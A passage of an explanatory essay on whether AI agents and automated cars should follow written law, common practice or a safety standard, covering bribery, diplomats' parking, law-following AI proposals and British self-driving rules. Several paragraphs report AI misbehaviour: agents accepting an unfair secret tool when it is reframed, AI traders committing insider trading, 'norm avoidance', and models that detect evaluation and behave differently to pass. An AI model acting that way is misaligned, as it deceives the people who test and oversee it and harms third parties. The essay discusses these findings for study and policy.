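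Prosecutors had not publicly charged the company. WilmerHale's *DOJ Announces First Enforcement of the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act* (2026) suggests several possible reasons, including that the payments may fall within the FCPA's exemption for routine actions. The 2023 law has no such exemption, so a payment could be legal for the company to make but a crime for the consul to accept. In that case, an agent that booked appointments for the company would be helping an official commit a crime, even if the company had committed none under the FCPA.

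### Diplomats and parking tickets

The FCPA pause was short, and its effect on bribery is unknown. Diplomats' parking tickets in New York are a better measure of what happens when enforcement changes but the rule doesn't. Police could ticket a diplomat's car, but until late 2002 immunity meant nobody could make the diplomat pay. Fisman and Miguel (2007), in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, counted more than 150,000 unpaid tickets in about five years, worth over $18 million. The most common violation was parking in a no-standing or loading zone, which often meant blocking somebody's driveway or business entrance.

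In October 2002 the State Department let the city take away the diplomatic plates of cars with three or more unpaid tickets. Violations fell by about 98%.

| Country | Unpaid violations per diplomat per year, before enforcement | After enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 249.4 | 0.15 |
| Egypt | 141.4 | 0.33 |
| Nigeria | 59.4 | 0.44 |
| Italy | 14.8 | 0.80 |
| Norway | 0.0 | 0.00 |

Kuwait's diplomats went from about one unpaid ticket each per working day to one every seven years. As with the Welsh drivers, an agent would have learned different things from these diplomats depending on when it watched them.

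Because no diplomat faced a penalty before 2002, Fisman and Miguel treated the differences between countries as evidence of norms that diplomats brought from home. After they adjusted for the size of each mission, a country rated as clean as Norway had about 80% fewer violations than one rated as corrupt as Nigeria. The pattern held when they also adjusted for national income. But the raw correlation between a country's corruption rating and its violations per diplomat was only about 0.18. Kuwait, the worst offender, had a better rating than most countries, and Colombia had no unpaid tickets despite a poor rating.

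Without penalties, diplomats also committed more violations the longer they stayed in New York, and the increase was particularly large among those from less corrupt countries. An agent trained on honest people's behavior might drift in a similar way if it keeps learning on the job, breaking the rule saves time, and nothing bad follows.

The fall in parking violations in 2002 is also a reason not to assume that people who obey a rule approve of it. The Kuwaiti diplomats probably complied to keep their plates, not because they had come to respect loading zones in a single month. An agent that learned only to avoid the penalty would go back to parking in the loading zone if the city stopped enforcing the rule.

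### Whether AI agents pay bribes

Very few published studies seem to test whether language-model agents offer bribes, advise users to pay them, or refuse to do either, and no well-known test compares the agents' answers across countries. The closest evidence comes from studies of other questions.

*Safety Instincts* (2025), a paper on training models to resist harmful requests, includes an example in which a user asks how parents bribe university officials to admit their children, saying the question is for a sociology paper. The original model explained the process step by step, beginning with how to find the right contact, while the retrained model refused. One exchange can't establish how either model usually behaves. The refusal also isn't obviously the better answer, since a university trying to prevent bribery would need much the same explanation.

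Explaining bribery is also different from paying a bribe. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) tested something closer to conduct, though not bribery. It offered agents in a competitive game a secret tool that would give them an unfair advantage. Two models refused when the offer described the tool as secret and unfair, but both accepted when the offer kept it private and exclusive and didn't mention unfairness.

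This is worrying for the AI agent at the port, because a customs agent is unlikely to call his $50 a bribe. He may call it a handling charge, or mention that his colleagues are working late and haven't eaten. A model that refuses "bribes" might well pay the same $50 when it is presented as a fee or as money for a meal.

A useful test would give agents the customs example and let them spend the money, since a model may condemn bribery in conversation and still approve an invoice for a bribe. Researchers could rename the payment without changing the facts, then change the country without changing the written law. If an agent paid in Laos and refused in Latvia under identical laws, it would be acting on what it had learned about each country's reputation. Researchers could then add a published tariff for express clearance, to check that the agent pays when the fee is lawful.

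## Proposals that AI agents obey the law as written

An agent trained on the freight company's records would pay the customs agent $50, because employees had always paid. To prevent this, its designers could make it refuse to do anything illegal, whatever the records show. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for AI agents in general. It defines a law-following AI as one that works loyally for its principal (the person or organisation it acts for) but refuses illegal orders and won't use illegal means to carry out lawful ones.

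The proposal concerns software that can do anything a person can do at a computer, as competently as an expert. It doesn't address robots, including self-driving cars. Traffic law is still a hard test for the proposal, because so many people break it.

Supporters of these proposals fear an "AI henchman" that treats the law only as a source of risk to its principal. Suppose nine extra days at the port would cost the company $5,000, and paying the $50 bribe carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $100,000 fine. The bribe and the expected fine total $150, so a henchman would pay. A law-following agent would refuse no matter how small the chance of a fine.

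Similar rules already apply to people who act for others. In American law, an employee has no duty to carry out an unlawful instruction, and a director who intentionally makes a company break the law violates a duty to the company.

### Which laws, and how strictly

O'Keefe and colleagues give priority to the central parts of constitutional and criminal law, along with basic tort law, which deals with wrongful injuries. They don't ask agents to obey literally every law, which they write may be too burdensome, and they say little about trivial rules. In their view, it matters much more that an agent refrains from murder than from jaywalking. They leave the full list of laws that agents should obey to later research.

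They also think an agent should sometimes be able to do things it predicts may be illegal, at least under some laws. One reason is that it can be hard to tell how a law applies to a particular case. Another is that legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop. For example, lawmakers in California and New York changed their jaywalking rules after people had ignored them for decades.

The proposal therefore firmly rules out the "third degree", because beating a suspect violates the kind of law it prioritizes, but it gives no firm answer about rolling through a stop sign.

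An agent also needs a way to decide what is illegal. O'Keefe and colleagues consider having it predict how a court would rule, ignoring any chance of bribing the judge or hiding evidence. This would separate what is unlawful from what goes unpunished, a distinction the agent can't learn from a log of human behaviour. Police may ticket only one driver in a hundred for rolling through a stop sign, but a court that heard the other 99 cases would probably find against those drivers too. The method works less well for rules that never reach a court, including many that bind government officials.

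### Officials who can't be sued

The paper makes its strongest case for agents that do government work. In one of its examples, a prisoner needs a daily dose of medicine to protect his eyesight. He says something disrespectful to a guard, and the warden forges a doctor's note to stop the medicine. The prisoner's sight is permanently damaged. Under American law he can sue the warden personally for violating his constitutional rights, and the state will probably cover the damages.

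If an AI agent runs the prison and does the same thing, the prisoner may have nobody to sue. The agent isn't a legal person, the staff who withheld the medicine were deceived, and some states have almost complete immunity from lawsuits. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that a legislature could fix this by letting the prisoner sue the government, but money wouldn't restore his sight. They would rather test agents for obedience to the law before a government may use them in such roles.

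They are unsure whether private companies should face the same requirement. The accountability argument is weaker for companies, since California, for example, can already restrict a robotaxi company's permit.

### Many copies of one agent

O'Keefe and colleagues also worry about AI agents replacing large numbers of officials. A ruler who wants to seize power illegally needs soldiers, police and civil servants to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. Agents loyal to the ruler would remove that obstacle.

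The danger is greater if the agents are copies of each other. Suppose an unlawful order needs the cooperation of 100 officials, each of whom has a 5% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

If 100 copies of one agent all respond in the same way, the chance that any of them refuses is only 5%. Real officials influence each other, so assuming they decide independently overstates the chance that at least one refuses. But a government of identical agents would still lose most of the protection that comes from people disagreeing. Designing the agents to obey the law is meant to replace that protection.

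It also creates a new risk, because a mistake about the law would spread to every copy of an agent, as it can in a fleet of cars that share software. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that a single judge could change how every law-following agent behaves, which would put great pressure on judges and magnify their errors. They suggest sending disputes about the law governing these agents to a randomly chosen panel of judges. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, warns that legal doctrine could become more centralised and brittle as AI agents take on more legal roles.

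### Who chooses the rules

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the law is a more legitimate basis for training AI agents than a company's ethics. In early 2024, Google tried to make the images from its Gemini model more diverse, and Gemini produced racially diverse pictures of German soldiers in 1943. This made many people worry that AI companies were building their employees' political views into their products. Statutes, by contrast, are made by elected legislatures, and courts have procedures for settling disagreements about what those statutes mean.

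This argument works best in a democracy. It gives an agent much less reason to obey a censorship law in a dictatorship, where the people subject to the law had no say in it.

Even in a democracy, someone has to turn the instruction "obey the law" into a design for an AI agent. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) lists five decisions this involves. The last column of the table below applies them to cases like those at the port and on the road.

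| Decision | Some of the options | What it could affect |
|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction | Where the agent operates; where its servers, developer or user are | Whether American, British or local bribery law applies at the port |
| Areas of law | Criminal law, tort, property, constitutional law | Whether a car has to obey parking rules as well as the law on dangerous driving |
| Interpretation | The words of a rule, or its purpose | Whether a slow roll through an empty junction can ever count as stopping |
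| Level of assurance | A probability of compliance, or a formal guarantee | How many missed stops per million are acceptable |
| Enforcement | Technical controls, legal penalties | Whether software blocks an illegal plan or the company pays a fine afterwards |

The paper mentions legislators, courts, developers and users as groups that could choose the jurisdiction. If developers make all five decisions, much of the advantage in legitimacy disappears. A company that trained its cars to obey criminal law but ignore parking rules could truthfully say that they followed the law it had selected. The argument from legitimacy is much stronger if a legislature makes these decisions, or at least requires companies to publish theirs.

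An agent that follows the law can update its rules when the law changes, which gives it a practical advantage over one that copies people, as the new Welsh speed limit showed. Kolt and colleagues suggest giving agents legal databases to consult while working, with separate entries for each jurisdiction. Somebody still has to keep the databases current and retest the agents after each change.

### Without a general duty to obey

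Many philosophers deny that people have a general moral duty to obey the law. In a 1973 article, "Is There a Prima Facie Obligation to Obey the Law?", the American philosopher M. B. E. Smith examined the usual grounds for such a duty, including the benefits people receive from government, their supposed consent to it, and the bad consequences of disobedience. He concluded that none of these gives every citizen even a weak duty to obey each law simply because it is the law. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz reached a similar conclusion in *The Authority of Law* (1979), and held that it applies even in a fairly just society.

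Neither was recommending crime, since people would have good reasons not to murder even without a statute. But a driver who rolls through a stop sign with nobody for miles around has broken the law and, on Smith's view, may have done nothing wrong. If people have no duty to stop there, it is unclear why their self-driving cars should be built to stop.

The reply is that the case for law-following AI doesn't depend on such a duty. O'Keefe and colleagues ask what kind of agent a society should allow people to build and use. A human driver can judge that a junction is empty and answer for the mistake if it isn't. People have less reason to trust an agent's moral judgment and may find it hard to hold the agent to account, so they can want agents to obey a rule reliably even if a wise person would sometimes break it.

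Raz's own work suggests another reply. He thought that people may adopt an attitude of respect for the law, though they don't have to, and that this attitude gives them a reason to obey. Designers could build agents that act as if they had this attitude, without claiming that everyone ought to share it.

These replies work well for stop signs and less well for unjust laws. Under Connecticut's old ban on contraceptives, a law-following agent would have refused to give a woman advice that might save her life. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that the law is an imperfect guide to morality and that agents may need other constraints too. Kolt and colleagues call compliance with the law a "lower bound", to which developers can add ethical rules. Such rules could stop an agent from doing something cruel but legal, but because they only add restrictions, they can't permit it to give the woman advice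 that the law forbids. To permit that advice, the designer would have to leave the bad law off the list or let the agent break it, and either choice requires the moral judgment that the proposal was supposed to reduce.

### Laws that expect some disobedience

Another objection is that lawmakers may not want people to follow a rule as strictly as it is written. O'Keefe and colleagues cite the legal scholar Kent Greenawalt, who observed that officials adopt broad rules because these are easy to draft and administer, without expecting full enforcement. An agent that obeyed such a rule perfectly would do more than the officials intended.

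A council that wants traffic to move at about 25 mph may post a limit of 20 because it knows that drivers usually exceed the limit by about 5 mph. A car that obeys the sign takes 180 seconds to cover a mile, 36 seconds longer than the council intended.

Scholars discussed the problem at a workshop in Cambridge in August 2025. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) compare automatic obedience to perfect enforcement, which people often resent even when they approve of the law. They cite a news report that Zurich scrapped a speed camera after it had issued millions in fines. They also cite research on what would happen if software monitored every website for breaches of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Rarely enforced rules would start to matter, even where legislators never intended to apply them so aggressively. The proceedings conclude that agents should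 probably not obey perfectly, at least for many laws.

The comparison with Zurich exaggerates the burden of obedience. A speed camera punishes people for what they have already done, whereas a car that keeps to the limit slows its passengers down but never gets them fined. Slower traffic also kills fewer people. The objection is stronger for a rule whose full observance helps nobody, such as one that makes a delivery robot wait at a red light beside an empty road.

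The argument also barely applies to the laws that O'Keefe and colleagues care about most. Legislatures ban murder because they want no one to commit it. Most of the rules that assume lenient enforcement are minor, and O'Keefe and colleagues already allow some flexibility with minor rules.

For those minor rules, lawmakers could write the tolerance down. If the council wants automated cars to drive at 25, it can pass a rule for them that says so. O'Keefe and colleagues expect that AI agents will need new laws of their own, and Kolt notes that lawmakers didn't write existing law with such agents in mind. A written tolerance would be public, and voters could object to it. Until lawmakers write one, a developer that lets its cars exceed the limit is guessing how much disobedience lawmakers expected.

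### One speed limit, many programs

Obeying the law "as written" also assumes that the wording determines what to do. *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), by Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues, describes an experiment on this. The researchers recorded a car's speed during a commute of about an hour and gave 52 programmers the data and the speed limits along the route. Each programmer worked alone on software to detect violations and issue tickets. The researchers told one group to apply the letter of the law, told another to apply its intent, and gave a third a detailed specification that lawyers had reviewed.

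For the same trip, some programs issued no tickets, while others issued one for every sensor reading above the limit. The programmers who had the detailed specification still disagreed, though less than the others did.

A simpler trip shows how this can happen. A car on a 30 mph road does 34 for 40 seconds, slows to 30 for two seconds, then does 34 for another 20. If a sensor records its speed once a second, the number of tickets depends on what the programmer counts as a violation:

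| What counts as a violation | Tickets |
|---|---|
| Each reading above the limit | 60 |
| Each unbroken period above the limit | 2 |
| Each trip that includes any speeding | 1 |
| Each reading above the usual British police tolerance of 35 mph | 0 |

The statute may state only that nobody shall exceed 30 mph. The first three programs all count the driver as having broken it, but they differ in how many violations they count. The fourth replaces the law with police practice, perhaps because its author thought this was what the law was meant to do.

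The experiment may be a better guide to issuing tickets than to driving. A car that never exceeds 30 gets no tickets under any of these programs, so an agent can avoid the disagreement by staying well within the law. This doesn't work where caution causes problems, such as when a car must briefly speed up to merge safely.

O'Keefe and colleagues also reply that older schemes for automatic obedience required programmers to translate laws into code, whereas current AI systems can read statutes and court decisions directly. An agent could look up how courts count violations instead of inventing its own method. But reading the law well doesn't settle whether an agent should follow a rule's words or its purpose, and the workshop proceedings treat that as a decision designers must make.

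Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, argues that an agent trained to satisfy the wording of a law will look for the nearest strategy that the wording doesn't forbid. If a rule requires cars to stop at the stop line, a car might cut through the petrol station on the corner and never reach the line. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, calls this kind of behaviour "norm avoidance". Some of his experiments let an agent create the conditions that stop a norm from applying.

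An agent that follows the purpose of a law needs to understand why the law exists. Hernandez Delgado thinks this turns the task back into teaching an agent human values, with all the disagreement that the law was supposed to avoid. That goes a little too far, because an agent only needs to know what stop signs are for, not a complete theory of right and wrong, to see that the detour through the petrol station defeats their purpose. Still, Elon Musk defended Tesla's rolling stops on safety grounds, and a car that follows the purpose of the law might reason the same way.

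Some laws also make custom relevant through their own wording. Negligence law generally requires reasonable care and leaves a jury to decide what was reasonable. According to Lawfare, jurors deciding whether somebody should have taken a precaution give much more weight to how common it is than to its cost or effectiveness, and language models do the same. An agent that obeys this kind of law has to know what people usually do. If most delivery firms leave parcels on icy steps, for example, a jury may be more willing to call that reasonable, and so may the agent.

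### What developers ask for, and what tests measure

AI companies already tell their models to respect the law, in documents that describe how the models should behave. Kolt and colleagues report that the 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec required models to comply with applicable laws. It also ranked instructions in a "chain of command" to determine which a model should follow when two conflicted.

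Anthropic took a different approach in the original constitution for its Claude models, published in 2023. It borrowed principles from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, a statement of ideals adopted by the United Nations, and from Apple's terms of service, a private contract. Neither covers whether an agent may jaywalk. The original also gave little guidance on what to do when its principles conflicted, which Anthropic tried to correct in the 2026 revision. According to Kolt and colleagues, the revision no longer incorporates legal texts in this way.

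Whether models obey the law is harder to establish. Most legal tests of AI measure knowledge and reasoning. OpenAI's o3 model earned several A+ grades on law school exams in spring 2025, but a model can explain the law of fraud correctly and still write a fraudulent advertisement. Kolt and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which AI systems acting as traders engaged in insider trading. They also cite tests of compliance, including several on particular laws such as the GDPR and the EU's AI Act, and describe the area as young.

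In NormGym, GPT-5.6 Sol mostly obeyed the invented rules once the researchers told it what they were. But every violation drew a penalty, so that result can't show how often the model would obey a rule that nobody enforced.

### Obedience during a test

Hernandez Delgado objects mainly on technical grounds, arguing that O'Keefe and colleagues never explain why it should be easier to make an agent obey the law than follow any other set of values. A developer may know exactly what the law requires and still have no reliable way to train an agent to do it. She does accept that lawmakers could impose duties on AI agents without making them legal persons, and points out that Spanish law already lets people sue investment funds that have no legal personality.

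O'Keefe and colleagues largely agree about the difficulty, saying that agents won't follow the law by default and that current training methods often fail. They argue for law over a company's values mainly on grounds of legitimacy, which doesn't make the training easier. Clear legal rules might at least make violations easier to recognise, since an examiner can check whether a car stopped more easily than whether it was driven considerately.

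Hernandez Delgado warns that an agent may still mislead its examiner through "performative compliance", obeying the law while it is being tested and breaking it later. She cites experiments in which models detected that they were being evaluated and changed their behaviour to pass.

If a car makes a full stop in all 3,000 of its test approaches, an examiner can ordinarily be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than one stop in 1,000. That calculation assumes that the car behaves the same way on the road as in the test. If the car can recognise the test, even 3 million perfect stops would be little evidence of what it does at an empty junction at night.

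Hernandez Delgado proposes a benchmark for identifying agents that obey the law in some settings but not others, along with monitoring after release and limits on what agents can do. Monitoring a car could be as simple as recording its speed at every stop line. An office agent is harder to check, because a lawful fee and a bribe may look the same in its payment records.

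## Proposals to judge automated driving by a safety standard

Some lawyers and engineers propose that an automated car should aim to drive as safely as it can, rather than to follow the letter of the law or common practice. It would break a traffic rule when keeping it would be more dangerous. A car that follows the law as written may refuse to drive onto the pavement to let an ambulance pass, while one that copies human drivers may mount the pavement just to get round a delivery van. Under a safety standard, somebody has to decide how safe is safe enough and what else may count besides safety.

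### Three questions for the public

In November 2018 the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, asked whether an automated car should ever mount the pavement, exceed the speed limit or edge through pedestrians. In their consultation paper, they asked separately about mounting the pavement to avoid a collision, to let an emergency vehicle pass and to keep traffic moving. They asked about speeding only within "current accepted tolerances". Edging through meant moving forward with some chance of injuring a pedestrian who stayed put. A car that can never do this might wait a very long time when crowds leave a football match.

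The consultation drew 178 responses from carmakers, police forces, charities, private individuals and others. *Ethics of automated vehicles* (Reed, Leiman and colleagues, 2021) reports that most respondents would let a car mount the pavement as a last resort to avoid a collision. A small majority would allow it at low speed to make way for an emergency vehicle, although the Highway Code tells human drivers to avoid doing so. Only about a third would allow it to keep traffic moving. Respondents' support depended on why the car was breaking the rule, though people who choose to answer a legal consultation don't represent the public.

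IAM RoadSmart's *Self driving cars, the law and the nitty-gritty* (2019) reports that most safety organisations agreed with the charity that an automated car should never speed, while motorists' groups generally accepted small excesses in rare circumstances. According to Reed and colleagues, opponents of speeding feared that any tolerance would become the real limit. Some added that tolerances exist because old speedometers were inaccurate and people's attention lapses, neither of which applies to a computer. IAM RoadSmart thought research might eventually show how an automated car could edge through pedestrians safely, but that this seemed some way off.

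In their 2019 analysis, the Scottish Law Commission and its English counterpart concluded that no digital highway code could set a precise rule for every situation. They suggested a forum where developers and regulators could agree how existing rules apply, rather than turning the answers into three new rules. They also pointed to Singapore's guidance, which ranks safety above traffic flow and discusses crossing double white lines to pass an illegally parked car.

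The commissions' final report, in January 2022, recommended that the government publish a safety standard. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) lists the three versions they had considered: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes a crash through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. Everyone who responded wanted automated cars to be safer than human drivers in general but disagreed about how much safer, so the commissions left the choice to ministers.

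### "Safely and legally"

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which applies in Great Britain, a car passes the "self-driving test" if its makers designed it to travel autonomously and it can do so "safely and legally". It travels safely if it meets an acceptably safe standard, and legally if it has an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction, which is roughly anything that would be an offence if a human driver did it.

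The Act therefore requires cars to drive legally as well as safely. A car that drove at 60 mph in thick fog on a 60 mph road would fail on safety. Doing 35 in a 30 zone whenever the surrounding traffic did would probably fail on legality, even if the car's maker could prove that this put nobody in more danger. But an acceptably low risk of breaking the law need not be zero, so a car that mounted the pavement once in a million miles to avoid a lorry could still pass. The test covers only cars that drive themselves, not supervised systems like Tesla's.

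The Act also requires ministers to write safety principles. These must be designed to make cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make roads safer overall. The Department for Transport published a draft of ten principles on 17 June 2026. The first is that cars should obey traffic law and the Highway Code, including speed limits. Others cover hazards, bad weather, predictable driving and emergency services, and one is meant to prevent a disproportionate increase in risk for any group of road users.

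The draft doesn't rank these principles. When an ambulance comes up behind a car on a narrow street, the Highway Code counts against driving onto the pavement to let it pass, while the duty to respond safely to emergency services may count in favour. The commissions asked about this situation in 2018, and developers still can't find the answer in the draft.

The consultation closed on 9 September, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). ITS UK, a transport technology association, supported the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules* (Salisbury, 2026) reports that MPs debated driverless cars on 25 November and that the minister, Justin Madders, confirmed that regulators would keep monitoring the cars once they are on the road.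 The Institute of the Motor Industry complained that the draft sets no requirements for the people who repair and recalibrate the cars.

The principles were still a draft in early December 2026. *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (Lightwood, 2026) reports that ministers plan to put them to Parliament in 2027. Both Houses have to approve them. *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (Beyond the Vote, 2026) gives late 2027 as the expected date for the full set of rules.

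### Real drivers or ideal ones

The phrase "careful and competent" comes from criminal law. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, driving is careless if it falls below what "would be expected of" a competent and careful driver, and dangerous if it falls far below. Because the test concerns what people may expect of a driver, a motorist can't escape conviction by proving that most people drive just as badly. The test is therefore closer to an injunctive norm than a descriptive one.

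The Department for Transport takes the same position. It considers the careful and competent driver better than the average one, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or skilled but careless. Under the tenth draft principle, any data a developer uses from human drivers should be "sufficiently representative" of British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and "follow traffic rules". That would stop a developer from presenting speeding as careful driving on the grounds that everyone does it.

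Drivers who follow every rule are hard to find, though. On British 30 mph roads, 57% of cars keep to the limit. If compliance on one road were independent of compliance on the next, the share of drivers who obeyed on five such roads in a row would be:

0.57⁵ ≈ 6%

The true share of perfectly lawful trips must be higher, because someone who obeys the law on one road is more likely to obey it on the next. But a developer that kept only those trips might still have to discard most of its recordings. It could instead join together the lawful stretches of everybody's driving, which would produce a composite driver who is careful and competent all day but doesn't correspond to any actual person.

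The benchmark is an ideal put together from things real drivers do some of the time, which is acceptable in a standard but leaves the details open. When the government first proposed it, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it, and many asked what it meant. A few respondents to a later call for evidence pointed out that the courts have never fixed an absolute standard either, according to the Department for Transport's summary. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, has tried to be more concrete for automated lane-keeping systems, defining a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

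Some people wanted a number instead, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. The Department for Transport replied that British trials are too small to show whether a car meets one. If careful drivers cause one death every 200 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 600 million miles without causing one before a regulator could be 95% confident that it was at least as safe. The draft therefore relies on behaviour that an examiner can observe before a car goes on sale. An examiner could also notice a habit that doesn't show up in crash figures, such as driving past waiting pedestrians.

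### A function that weighs the risks

Reed and colleagues doubt that a car can use rules or demonstrations to decide when to break a rule. Nobody can write a rule for every situation. Crashes are rare, so recordings of driving contain few examples of how to avoid them, and a car that copies those recordings doesn't learn why the drivers acted as they did. Reed and colleagues propose that public bodies define an "ethical goal function", a formula that scores the possible outcomes of each action according to what society values. The car would calculate the scores and choose the best action.

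They don't publish a finished function, but their pavement case shows how one could work. A simple version would have the car choose the action with the lowest cost:

cost = Σ (chance of each harm × its severity) + w × delay

Here w is the weight on each minute of delay. Suppose a lorry is drifting towards the car on a narrow street.

The car first estimates that if it stays on the road and brakes, it has a 20% chance of a collision with a severity of 10, which gives an expected harm of 2.

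The car then calculates the risk of mounting the pavement at walking pace. The pavement looks empty, but there is a 1% chance that the sensors have missed somebody. Hitting a pedestrian has a severity of 50, so this adds 0.5 to the risk. A 5% chance of a burst tyre, with a severity of 1, adds 0.05. The total risk is 0.55, and the car mounts the pavement.

If people are coming out of a shop and the chance of hitting one is 5%, mounting costs 2.55 and the car stays on the road. Now take away the lorry and suppose that an oncoming van is blocking the street. Nobody is in danger, but using the empty pavement would save the people in the queue ten minutes between them. The choice then depends on w:

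| Situation | Cost of staying | Cost of mounting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorry drifting over, pavement looks empty | 2.0 | 0.55 | Mount |
| Lorry drifting over, people leaving a shop | 2.0 | 2.55 | Stay |
| Street blocked, w = 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.55 | Stay |
| Street blocked, w = 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.55 | Mount |

The same method would set the car's speed based on road conditions, the weather and whether other people are present. Because faster driving is more dangerous, a function that gave most weight to safety might choose speeds below the limit more often than above it.

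Goal functions don't solve the problem of rare events. The public can decide how bad it is to hit a pedestrian, but the car still needs data to estimate how likely that is. Reed and colleagues also argue that AI can't learn human values from behaviour, so people have to write the function. They were judging the systems of 2021, and today's language models can explain why cars should keep off pavements. The stronger reason for people to write the function is that voters should be able to see the weights and change them, even if a car could infer what the public wants.

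### Exceptions already in the law

Existing traffic law is less rigid than the argument for goal functions may suggest. Prakken's *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law* examines the Dutch rules. Most are concrete, but Article 5 of the Road Traffic Act forbids anyone to endanger or impede traffic. Prakken reads it as prohibiting dangerous driving that no specific rule forbids, and as creating an implicit exception to the specific rules when following one would cause danger or obstruction. The exception prevails because Article 5 is in a statute, which outranks the regulation containing the specific rules.

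Prakken also thinks that an automated car should be guided by rules without being governed by them. He mentions a car that goes slightly over the speed limit in a queue where everyone does, which he calls illegal but socially acceptable. This differs from his point about Article 5, that a driver who breaks a specific rule to avoid danger may have acted lawfully. A safety standard could justify that driver, but it could justify speeding in the queue only if keeping to the limit was more dangerous.

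German courts have read exceptions into flat prohibitions too. The traffic code requires drivers to stop at a red light and has no written exception for a signal stuck on red, but courts have accepted that a driver who has waited long enough to be sure the signal is broken may cross with great care. Germany's statute on minor offences also excuses a breach that averts an immediate danger, if there was no other way to avert it and the interest protected substantially outweighs the one harmed.

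The simple function above has neither of those conditions. It makes the car mount the pavement whenever the penalty for doing so is even slightly lower than the penalty for staying, and it counts delay as well as danger. A designer could require the penalty for mounting to be less than half the penalty for staying. The car would then still mount the pavement to escape the lorry (0.55 against 2), but not to clear the blocked street (0.55 against 1). It would be simpler and safer to leave out delay when deciding whether the car should break a rule.

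*Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, a paper in the University of Michigan's Journal of Law and Mobility, starts from the duty of care that road users owe each other. In ordinary driving, the car follows the traffic code. If somebody else creates a danger by breaking the rules, the car may depart from the code to avoid a crash, but not by violating its duty to a third person. For example, it could cross a double yellow line into an empty lane to avoid a driver who has pulled out. If a cyclist were in that lane, the car couldn't swerve into them, even if it calculated that doing so would cause less total harm.

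### Who should adapt to whom

These proposals mostly take human driving as given and address how automated cars should fit in. The philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids questioned that assumption in "Automated Cars Meet Human Drivers" (2018). They point out that people and automated cars drive differently and form expectations of each other differently, which can cause crashes when they share a road. One solution is to make automated cars drive more like people, but copying dangerous behavior such as speeding would preserve the danger.

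Nyholm and Smids argue that society should also consider making human driving more like automated driving, for instance with devices that keep cars within the speed limit. If automated cars turn out to be much safer, people who still want to drive may have a duty to accept such precautions. They also consider having a person and an automated system share the driving, since full automation may not be best everywhere.

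Speed limiters restrict drivers' freedom, which is the obvious objection to them, but drivers have no legal right to exceed the limit, and the people they endanger by speeding haven't agreed to the risk. New cars in the EU must already have a speed assistant, although the driver can override it. If more drivers kept to the limit, Tesla's argument that a law-abiding car disrupts traffic would be much weaker. But replacing or refitting older cars takes many years, and automated cars need a way to share the road in the meantime.

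### Who sets the weights

In the blocked street, a tenfold change in w sent the car onto the pavement. Reed and colleagues want elected politicians to choose such numbers after public deliberation, within a framework agreed at the United Nations. Each country could choose its own values, and a car would switch functions at the border. Reed and colleagues reject a proposal to give passengers an "ethical knob" to set how far the car favours them over other people, because a passenger's selfish setting might lead to somebody's death.

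Many respondents to the commissions also wanted the government to decide. The Scottish Law Commission quotes a warning from Transport Systems Catapult, a technology centre, that ethics could become part of a carmaker's "brand DNA", with cars cutting in more aggressively to save time. The National Franchised Dealers Association preferred to let buyers choose between brands. Leaving the choice to buyers might work if they alone bore the risk, but pedestrians bear it too and have no say in which cars other people buy.

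Public consultation doesn't guarantee that the people most at risk take part. The Department for Transport received 80 responses to its 2025 call for evidence on the safety principles. Nine came from insurers, seven from developers and manufacturers, and none from disability groups, although rules on when cars may use the pavement matter more to blind pedestrians than to most people. The department also commissioned six public workshops. According to BIBA (2026), an insurance brokers' association, the organisations that ran this research included Nick Reed's consultancy, Reed Mobility. Reed also led the 2021 paper. Participants moderately supported the careful and competent benchmark, and supported it more once they understood that it meant better than average.

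Setting the weights also leaves part of the decision to the manufacturer, whose software estimates the probabilities. If the software puts the chance of an unseen pedestrian at 0.1% instead of 1%, the weighted total for mounting the pavement falls from 0.55 to 0.1. That equals the total for waiting in the blocked street even with the lower weight on delay, so a slightly more optimistic estimate would send the car onto the pavement. Regulators would therefore have to check the estimates as well as the weights. The National Physical Laboratory made a related point in the commissions' consultation, that an ethics policy has limited value unless tests show that the car can carry it out.

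### Whether other people can predict the car

A flat ban on driving on the pavement lets pedestrians stop worrying about cars. Under the goal function, the car escaping the lorry mounts the pavement if it estimates the chance of hitting somebody at below 3.9%, and stays on the road if the estimate is higher. A person standing outside the shop can't know whether the car's estimate will be below that threshold.

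Reed and colleagues accept that automated cars have to be predictable. They cite a study by Goodall in which other vehicles hit automated cars from behind 4.8 times as often as they hit cars with human drivers, probably in part because of where and when the automated cars stopped. If every brand used the same function, people might gradually learn how the cars behave, but Reed and colleagues would let brands differ in comfort and driving style, which would make that harder.

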